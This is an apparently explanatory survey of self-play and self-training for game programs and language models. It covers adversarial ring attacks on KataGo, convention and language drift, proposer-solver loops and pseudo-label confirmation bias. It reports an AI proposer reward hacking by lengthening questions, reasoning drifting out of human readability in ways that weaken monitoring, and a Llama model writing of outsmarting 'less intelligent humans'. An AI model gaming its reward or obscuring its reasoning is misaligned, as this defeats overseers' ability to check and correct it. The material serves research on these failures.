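Let $u(a,b)$ be the first player's expected score when the players use strategies $a$ and $b$. The second player's score is $-u(a,b)$. Suppose two separate training runs find the equilibria $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$. Then

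$$u(a,b)\ge u(a',b)\ge u(a',b').$$

The first inequality holds because $a$ is a best reply to $b$. The second holds because $b'$ keeps $a'$ to the lowest possible score. Swapping the two equilibria gives the same inequalities in the other direction, so all these scores are equal. A player from one run can therefore face a player from the other without lowering its expected score, and no opponent, human or machine, can push that score below this shared value.

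In a balanced game, such a player never loses on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. But the training method has to be suitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always switched to whatever beats its latest version would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

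### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

The guarantee applies only to a full solution, and no program has solved Go. AlphaGo Zero's longest run played 29 million games of at most 722 moves, so it produced at most 21 billion of the roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions. The network has to generalise to the rest from data that contain mainly positions that arise when versions of the same program play each other.

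Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to attack KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mostly through self-play. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it.

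The most likely explanation is a gap in the training data. A strong player has little reason to attack a ring slowly, so such positions rarely occur in self-play. If the network evaluates them wrongly, few game results will correct it, and the search relies on the same evaluation. This is a failure of what Schaul calls coverage, and it can happen even though the rules always identify the winner correctly.

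Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new forms of the ring trick. Changing the network design didn't solve the problem, so the design is unlikely to be the whole cause. The results also suggest that training on examples of one failure may do little to prevent variations of it.

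### Two conventions that don't fit together

In a cooperative game, self-play can go wrong even if the players solve the game perfectly. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each has to choose a side. Each scores 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

One group of drivers trains together and settles on driving on the left, while another settles on the right. Drivers get full marks within their own group, and none could do better by changing alone. But when drivers from different groups meet, they score 0. More training within each group won't help, because neither group has any sign that something is wrong.

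The problem gets worse as the number of conventions grows. If a game has ten independent choices of this kind and each group settles them at random, the chance that two groups agree on all ten is 1 in 1,024. The rules of the game don't reveal which conventions other people use, so by the data-processing inequality, a system can't learn them by playing against itself, however much computing power it has. Go is different because its rules determine the best move.

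### Self-play among diplomats

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once and need each other's help to advance. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. The players divide a fixed total score, but two can gain by cooperating against a third, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply.

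In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, to play Diplomacy by self-play with no human data. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions per turn, and random search almost never finds the good ones. DORA made small changes to promising actions, altering the orders of neighbouring units together. The researchers built this bias into the search, but the bias contains no human strategy.

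In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA became superhuman. In the seven-player version, one DORA agent did badly among six agents that had learned from human games, but a single agent trained on human games also did extremely poorly among six copies of DORA. The second result would be hard to explain if DORA were just weak, so the two groups had apparently learned incompatible conventions. The map and the enormous choice of actions probably didn't cause the problem, since the two-player version has both.

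A possible remedy is to start self-play from a model that has learned to imitate people. This improved DORA's results among human-like players, but according to Bakhtin and colleagues, the later self-play still moved it away from human conventions. They therefore kept human play in the objective throughout training. If $\tau$ is a policy that imitates people, each player maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

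This penalty has the same form as the one that keeps a language model near its reference model, but here it also affects which convention the players settle on, and it has to be strong enough to rule out the wrong one. Suppose people drive on the left 90% of the time. The best policy gives each side a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the chance that the other driver picks the same side. With $\lambda=0.5$, self-play has only one stable outcome, in which everyone drives on the left about 98% of the time. With the weaker penalty $\lambda=0.1$, it could also settle on the right, with drivers choosing that side more than 99.9% of the time.

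*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested this kind of penalty during play. With $\lambda=0.1$, the program predicted human moves in 226 Diplomacy games as accurately as a pure imitator and scored much higher in play. With $\lambda=0.001$, it was stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty.

Bakhtin and colleagues then used the penalty in self-play training to produce Diplodocus. Diplodocus draws $\lambda$ from a range of values, because some people follow convention more closely than others. During planning, it models the other players as staying fairly close to human play but uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves. It can therefore take advantage of human conventions without having to copy human mistakes.

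Two versions of the program played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and all the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. This is strong evidence that human data can fix the drift of self-play in no-press Diplomacy.

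### Negotiators who stopped using English

English is also a convention that the rules of a task don't determine. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents first learned from human conversations and then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the items they obtained.

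When both agents kept learning from each other, their English deteriorated, and some messages repeated the same few words many times. The reward did not require good English, and because the two agents changed together, each could adapt to the other's odd phrases. The researchers responded by keeping one agent fixed as an imitator of people, so the other had to use language that its partner understood. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

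In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, and the English drifted. Scoring the English for fluency with a language model helped preserve its grammar, but the words could still change meaning. Also requiring the English to match a picture gave the best results.

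Lu and colleagues tried a different approach in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). They let an agent practise the task, used it to generate examples, and trained an earlier copy of the agent on those examples. The new agent then began the next round. They hoped useful habits would survive this step more easily than strange ones, and the method did reduce drift. Both remedies still needed human language, either to train the initial agents or to judge their messages.

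### Drift without a partner

A language model can develop strange language even without a partner. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can change freely as long as it leads to correct answers. This matters for safety because developers read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing.

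Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this problem (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They write $P$ for the distribution of human reasoning and answers, $\pi$ for the model's, and $x$ for a problem, and define language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

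Drift is large when the model rarely writes what people would write. Suppose a problem can be solved in plain English or in a private shorthand, and people use plain English 90% of the time. A model that does the same has zero drift. If it uses plain English 1% of the time, its drift is 3.8, and if it uses it once in a million times, its drift is 12.1. The reward is the same in all three cases, as long as plain English and the shorthand give the right answer equally often.

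Sullivan and Koller's first theorem generalises this by showing that training that never lowers the expected reward can let drift grow without limit. Their second theorem shows that drift has a finite limit under supervised training, because the model must keep matching a fixed set of texts, including the reasoning in them. Both theorems describe only what is possible under each kind of training, so a particular supervised run could still drift more than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

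A third theorem states that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude from this that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up performance. But their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. If people sometimes get a problem wrong and a model almost never does, the model's drift will be large even if its reasoning is perfectly clear. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the model keeps the usual human reasoning but reaches better answers, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. The model could instead learn to write sound arguments that people rarely think of but can easily follow. So the theorem doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must reduce performance, and Sullivan and Koller haven't tested that claim experimentally.

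Some practical evidence suggests that making a model's reasoning readable to people can reduce its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this mixing made the reasoning easier to read but reduced the model's performance. Jose (2025) found that some leading models' reasoning contained passages that people couldn't read, and that removing these passages considerably harmed performance.

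Sullivan and Koller tested the idea that drift appears when a model has to learn something new. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. For each model, they did five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised training on written solutions. To measure the legibility of the models' reasoning, they cut each piece short at different points and had three other language models guess the final answer without seeing the problem.

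For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than supervised training, even when the runs had similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often went on to write and answer further questions, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more of the task itself. This fits the hypothesis, but three models and one set of problems are limited evidence, and the newness of the task was not the only difference between Qwen and the other two. After reinforcement learning, Llama was right only 23% of the time and Gemma 12%, so some of their unclear reasoning may simply have been bad reasoning.

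They also tested whether separate runs of the same model could follow each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse at this than supervised runs, but for Qwen they were better. Sullivan and Koller conclude that Llama and Gemma drifted in a different direction in each run. If so, a model might be poor at monitoring the reasoning of another model trained on the same problems. But the supervised runs all imitated the same written solutions, which would make them easier for each other to follow even if the reinforcement learning runs had developed no private language.

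## Can a language model improve by setting its own problems?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs a large supply of problems, and people usually write them. In proposer-solver training, a language model writes them instead. The proposer sets a task, the solver attempts it, and reinforcement learning updates both roles. Ideally, the tasks get harder as the solver improves, just as a Go program's opponent gets stronger in self-play. The rules of Go guarantee that every game is valid and has a definite result, but a language model can easily write a problem that makes no sense or that it can't answer.

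### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided both difficulties by using short computer programs as problems. A single model plays both roles. As proposer, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, it sees part of this information and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, and the input is 5, so the output is 11. The solver may get any of three tasks:

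- In deduction, it predicts the output, 11, from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input for which the program gives 11. Any input that works counts as correct.
- In induction, it writes the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. Pairs that it hasn't seen then test its program.

Python runs each task's program twice, and the task enters the training pool only if the program finishes without an error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output both times. This kind of filter is called a data gate. Python also marks the solver's answers, so the loop has an external check on both its questions and its answers.

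The "zero" in the name means no task data. The only training problem people wrote was an example program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues report that the model can start without it. But the model is pretrained and can read and write Python before the loop begins. People also supplied the interpreter, the three types of task and the prompts.

### How hard should a problem be?

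A problem teaches the solver little if it always succeeds or always fails, because training works by making the better attempts more likely. If all the attempts are equally good, it has nothing to choose between. Let $\bar r$ be the solver's success rate over several attempts at a task. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

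Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a different rule in a system without an interpreter. Two copies of a pretrained model take the two roles, and the problems are in mathematics. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}}=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

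minus a penalty for repetition. The penalty equals the share of the batch that similarly worded problems make up, so a problem whose near-copies fill a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. Before that penalty, the two rules give these rewards:

| Solver's success rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver completes at least once, while R-Zero gives it for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. At a success rate of $p$, the variance of a pass-or-fail score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. R-Zero's target therefore gives training the most contrast between good and bad attempts. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the reward for very hard tasks also depends heavily on luck. If the solver has a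 5% chance of success and makes ten attempts, there is about a 60% chance that it fails every time and the proposer gets nothing. If it succeeds once, the reward is 0.9.

The more important difference between Absolute Zero and R-Zero is what they measure. Absolute Zero measures how often the solver is correct, because running the code in Python gives the right output. R-Zero measures how often the solver's ten answers agree, which can't be zero, since at least one answer always matches the most common one. If all ten answers are the same wrong one, R-Zero treats the problem as too easy. If five are the same wrong answer and the other five all differ, the proposer gets the maximum reward and R-Zero trains the solver to give the wrong answer.

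R-Zero limits this risk with a filter. The proposer writes 8,000 candidate problems, and the solver trains only on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. Low agreement often means the problem is ambiguous or the pseudo-label is unreliable. The filter can't detect when the solver tends to repeat the same mistake on a well-posed problem.

### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, already specialised for code, from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6.

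Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on Python. Several models trained on human-written mathematics problems scored higher, with the best reaching 45.8.

The size of the gain depended on the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest Qwen model seemed to plateau, but the larger two kept improving beyond 200 training steps. The coding version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started behind the general version in mathematics and finished slightly ahead. These results suggest that much of the improvement came from the prior the models had already learned.

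In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training the model to set better problems accounted for only a fifth of the gain. The general 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and to 45.4 when they trained only the solver and just prompted the model for problems. Showing the proposer some of its past tasks and asking for something different mattered more, since the final score was only 43.8 without this step. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train the proposer at all. A frozen model rewrites tasks, and the solver's current performance determines which rewrites to keep.

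The Llama model also produced some disturbing reasoning, in one case writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. They report several instances but not how often they occurred. Strange text is weak evidence that a model has a plan, but it strongly suggests a gap in the training signal, because Python checks only the answers, not the reasoning.

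### R-Zero's gains and decline

R-Zero also improved its models without an outside check on the answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, and one with 8 billion gained about 5. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics on all four models tested. This isn't surprising, because R-Zero practises mathematics and Absolute Zero practises programming.

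Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, at least for the smaller model. Problems from an untrained proposer produced about a third of the mathematics gain for the 4-billion-parameter model and about two thirds for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time on the 4-billion-parameter model. Without the repetition penalty, the mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Without the filter, it fell to 47.4, and the score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, barely above the 26.3 the model scored before any training. The improvement in general reasoning therefore depended on filtering the problems, even though the filter used no correct answers.

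Models of every size got worse after enough rounds, and smaller ones did so sooner. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked in the first round, while the 4-billion model improved for three rounds and then dropped sharply. Most of the improvement came early. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the 4-billion model's overall average rose from 27.1 to 34.3 in the first round and to 34.9 in the second, then fell to 34.6 in the third.

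This pattern also occurs when models don't set their own problems. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues studied two Qwen mathematics models that trained on pseudo-labels. After three rounds, the smaller model had gained 3.2 points and the larger one 5.3, but further training helped little or made them worse.

### A few thousand human examples

Several of R-Zero's developers then tested whether a little human data could prevent the decline, using a system called R-Few (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*). R-Few draws on 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, which gives it about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The proposer receives between zero and five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and self-generated questions that it answers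 correctly between 30% and 70% of the time.

*SPICE* (2025) bases each problem on a document. The proposer reads a passage from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the text. This gives the solver a target that doesn't depend on its own output. It also gives the proposer information that the solver lacks, which it wouldn't have if both roles relied only on the same weights.

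SPICE's proposer reward resembles R-Zero's, but it is expressed through the variance of the solver's results. For a valid question, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\text{Var}-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

If each answer is marked either right or wrong, a question that the solver gets right half the time scores 1. A question it gets right 10% or 90% of the time scores 0.28, and one it never gets right scores 0.04.

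Yu and colleagues compared these systems on nine sets of test problems in mathematics and general reasoning. They took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper instead of training those systems again. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full human set.

| System | Task data from outside the model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
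| Absolute Zero | one trivial program | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | a large set of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the human data scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner, which was trained on all of it. This lead is fragile because it comes entirely from one set of competition problems, AMC, on which R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight sets, General-Reasoner was ahead by about a tenth of a point on average. On the smaller model, training on all the human data was clearly better. The results still show that a small amount of human data can help a lot, since R-Few beat R-Zero on both models even with the 1% pool.

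R-Few's advantage over R-Zero may come from drifting less. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer texts naturally contain more distinct pairs. R-Zero's questions also became harder, apparently because they were longer and not because they required deeper reasoning.

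Yu and colleagues regard this as reward hacking. A proposer rewarded for difficulty and unusual wording can score higher on both by making its questions longer. R-Few's questions also became harder, but their length and variety stayed stable.

In R-Few, the human examples guide the proposer and also give the solver some correct answers. Yu and colleagues found that scores fell when they removed the proposer's training, its warm-up or the selection by difficulty. None of these tests separates the two uses of human data, so it isn't clear whether the model needed better questions, better answers or both. In another test, human examples from a given subject usually improved performance in that subject most, while examples from mathematics helped more widely. Developers can therefore choose examples to gain some control over what the model learns.

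In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver find documents with a search engine instead of relying on a fixed collection. The proposer writes questions that require different numbers of search steps, and neither role trains on human-written questions or answers. As with SPICE, the system needs no human questions because it has access to a great deal of human-written text.

### What happens without a data gate

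R-Zero's decline could be due to bad problems, a bad reward or both. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Survive or Collapse*. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write Python programs and predict their output, and they varied three parts of the loop.

The data gate let a program into the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, anything in a readable format got in. The solver's reward depended either on Python's output or on agreement among 16 of its own answers. Under the agreement reward, if 12 of the 16 answers are "7", each of those gets a reward of 0.75 whether or not 7 is correct. The proposer got a larger reward when the solver failed, which was judged against either Python's output or an output the proposer had claimed.

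Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators. Its programs always return a single whole number, and the model had no experience of the language from pretraining. These were the final accuracies:

| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | real output | real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | real output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
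| On | own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | own claim | real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | real output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it. Tests of two related skills, finding inputs and writing code, showed the same pattern.

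The third row is perhaps the most surprising. The model did almost as well when Python's real outputs played no part in either reward as when they determined both. Python still checked every program before it entered the pool, however, so the loop was not closed. The result suggests that a system can sometimes do without an external check on its answers if its questions are checked externally.

Without the gate, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, which earns the maximum agreement reward whether or not the answer is right. After about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost never correct. Once all the answers earn the same reward, training cannot favor one over another, so the solver cannot recover.

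Rewards based on real outputs failed for another reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output can change between runs, such as ones that print an unordered set of words. No prediction can be reliably right for such a program, so the reward becomes uninformative. This explains why the model stopped learning, but it is a weaker explanation for why accuracy fell from 14% to almost zero. An uninformative reward alone should leave a model roughly where it started, so something in these tasks probably also rewarded bad habits.

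### When a grounded reward is enough to prevent collapse

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. Their results on an artificial language qualify the second conclusion. With the gate off and the solver judged by real outputs, accuracy was 0.50 or 0.58, close to the 0.53 before training. A grounded reward alone therefore prevented collapse, although it did not clearly improve accuracy.

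Pu and colleagues reply that a language with only one possible output per program does the gate's job automatically. This is reasonable, but it changes the conclusion. The loop needs problems with definite answers, and a gate is one way to get them. Once the problems had definite answers, the choice of reward made a large difference, since the agreement reward still led to collapse without the gate.

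The differences among the better runs in the artificial language are also small. Each score comes from 150 test problems, so its standard error is about 0.04. The scores of 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it differ by three problems.

The proposer's reward may also have made collapse more likely than it would be in Absolute Zero. Pu and colleagues define the reward as one minus the solver's success rate, even when that rate is zero. An impossible task therefore gets the maximum reward, whereas Absolute Zero would give it none, so these experiments don't show that Absolute Zero's reward would fail as badly without a gate.

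### The grounded-proposer paradox

Judging the proposer by real outputs made the Python runs collapse faster when the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded-proposer paradox. They argue that a proposer with access to real outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can reach agreement more quickly.

The evidence for this is thin. In Python, the two runs collapsed at different speeds but both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run that gave the proposer real outputs finished at 0.38, and the run without them finished at 0.18. Pu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the difference between runs could be chance. They also argue elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which seems to conflict with the idea that clean tasks speed it up.

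The experiments give good reason not to judge a self-teaching system by its proposer alone. With the gate on, the same combination of rewards reached 0.67 in Python.

### Small leaks and the supply of new problems

A real gate will sometimes let bad tasks through. To test the effect, Pu and colleagues admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed the check, while both rewards relied on the model's own outputs. Admitting 5% of them only reduced test accuracy from 0.674 to 0.668, but in training, the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% were admitted, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

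These percentages are shares of the failed programs, not of the training pool. For example, if nine in ten proposals fail the check, admitting 5% of the failures makes them about 31% of the admitted tasks. Admitting even a small share of failures can therefore have a large effect when the proposer writes mostly bad problems.

The damage can also go unnoticed on a broad test. At the 40% leak, the model almost completely lost the skill it was practising, but its average score over several kinds of task was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

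Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps, followed by a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate. It is hard to see why a leak would do so much more harm when it starts later, so the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

Even with a perfect gate, the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly for about the first 160, then more slowly from old tasks. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new programs were entering the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because there were too few problems at the right level for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest controlling difficulty better or occasionally adding new tasks from outside.

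### Problems that are worth solving

A data gate can reject a broken problem, but a valid problem can still be useless for training. For example, a proposer might fill its programs with pointless steps that make them hard without teaching the solver anything. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that a proposer can learn to exploit its reward in self-play. According to Pu and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues' remedy, self-guided self-play, adds a third role, a guide that scores each problem for relevance. A system could use both a guide and a gate, since the guide's score influences how the model learns from a problem, while a gate excludes it.

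In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) state a more general condition, that new problems have to contain something the model can still learn. A thousand programs that differ only in their variable names add almost nothing. Programs that scramble their input as thoroughly as a good cipher don't help either, because the model can't find the pattern. Finzi and colleagues found the same distinction between simple, chaotic and structured cellular automata.

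The solver's success rate is a poor measure of what a problem can teach. Suppose a solver gets two problems right half the time. One requires a method that applies to hundreds of other problems, and the other requires an obscure fact. R-Zero gives both the same reward. SOAR, another system in which a teacher sets problems for a student, instead rewards the teacher for the student's real progress. This reward is much closer to the goal, but measuring progress requires some test problems with trustworthy answers, so SOAR still needs an outside check.

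Developers can also restrict what the proposer writes about. Tool-R0, a self-play system for teaching models to use software tools, has its proposer work from task specifications. These specifications provide coverage, one of Schaul's three conditions, but the proposer still writes the problems.

Seed examples can also broaden coverage, depending on how they are used. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, prompts that drew on the whole pool of 175 seed tasks produced the widest range of queries. Adding a few examples to each prompt, or repeatedly modifying a single example, kept the range close to that of the original tasks. Prompts based on topics produced a range between the two. In general, seeds also shifted the queries towards the area that the seed tasks covered, which is useful if the seeds represent the intended task but harmful if they leave out something important.

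### Which ingredient did the work

Among the possible sources of Absolute Zero's gains, the evidence is strongest for the model's pretrained skill in reading and writing code. The same method gave Llama less than a third of the gain it gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and an untrained proposer was almost as useful as a trained one. Python's contribution is harder to measure because Zhao and colleagues did not test the method without it. Pu and colleagues' experiments suggest that Python mattered at least as much for rejecting bad problems as for marking answers.

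R-Zero had neither an interpreter nor human examples, so its early gains must have come from knowledge already in the pretrained model. The filter and the repetition penalty made that knowledge usable for a few rounds. People designed both and chose mathematics, where it is easy to tell whether two answers match, but none of these choices let the system detect when its majority answer was wrong.

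R-Few's extra improvement came from human examples, but its experiments don't show whether the examples helped more by guiding new questions or by supplying correct answers. SPICE needed neither examples nor an interpreter because its documents supplied facts and answers. SPICE's advantage over R-Zero is therefore evidence that outside information helps, but not that people have to write it into a system by hand.

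## What happens when a model also grades its own answers?

R-Zero couldn't detect when its majority answer was wrong, because the model that solved the problems also supplied the answers used to grade them. Researchers had run into the same difficulty years earlier when they tried to train image classifiers with fewer labels. A classifier can learn from a few labelled photographs, label the rest itself and then train on these pseudo-labels. But if it mistakes a cat for a dog, the next round of training makes it more confident in that mistake.

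### Confident mistakes in image classifiers

The field calls this problem confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave their network correct labels for either 500 or 4,000 photographs and had it label tens of thousands of others.

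With 500 correct labels, only about one photograph in each training batch of 100 had one. Arazo and colleagues tried raising this to at least 16. They also tried mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label in the same proportions. This discourages the network from becoming too sure of anything. The error rates were:

| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
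|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 correct labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, pseudo-labels alone may have increased the error. A network that ignored the unlabelled photographs had an error of about 44%, though it was tested on different images and trained with some extra aids. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels get scarcer and depends on how accurate the earliest pseudo-labels are.

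The method also used human-supplied knowledge that the ten classes were equally common. One term in the loss penalised the network for putting too many photographs in one class, and another rewarded confident predictions. When Arazo and colleagues weakened the first term and strengthened the second, the error with 500 labels reached 84%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

### When neighbours correct a mistake

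Pseudo-labels can still produce a classifier that is more accurate than the one that wrote them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that this happens if the data meet certain conditions. They call two photographs neighbours if small alterations, such as a slight shift, can turn both into the same image. The conditions are:

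- The original classifier mislabels less than a third of each class.
- Any small group of photographs from one class, together with its neighbours, makes up more than three times as much of the class as the group alone.
- Photographs from different classes are rarely neighbours.

Training must also push the new classifier to give a photograph and its altered versions the same label. Consider a group of cats that the old classifier labelled as dogs. The photographs most similar to them are mostly cats with the right label, and these outnumber the mislabelled ones. If the new classifier copies the wrong labels, it has to either contradict the correct labels or treat near-identical photographs differently. Both raise its loss, so the classifier with the lowest loss corrects most of the mistakes.

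Let $c$ be the factor by which groups expand when their neighbours join them, or one divided by the largest share of any class that the old classifier mislabels, whichever is smaller. Let $\mu$ limit the share of photographs that an alteration can move into another class. The theorem is then

$$\text{new error}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{old error})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If the old classifier mislabels 10% of every class, groups expand sixfold ($c=6$) and $\mu$ is 0.5%, the new error is at most 5.2%. At $c=3$, the first term equals the old error, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

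These conditions are hard to check on real photographs, although Wei and colleagues found some support for the second in images from a generative model. Someone also has to know which alterations are harmless. Chad and Jordan are both countries and men's names, and they caused the word lists to drift from one to the other, which shows what happens when neighbours belong to different classes. The theorem covers training on one fixed set of pseudo-labels, whereas many language-model loops replace their pseudo-labels at every step.

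### Five votes on a two-answer question

Language models often write pseudo-labels by majority vote, as R-Zero's solver did. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of five independent attempts are right is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.68.$$

Majority voting favors the answer a model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 32% of the time with five attempts and 2% of the time with 101.

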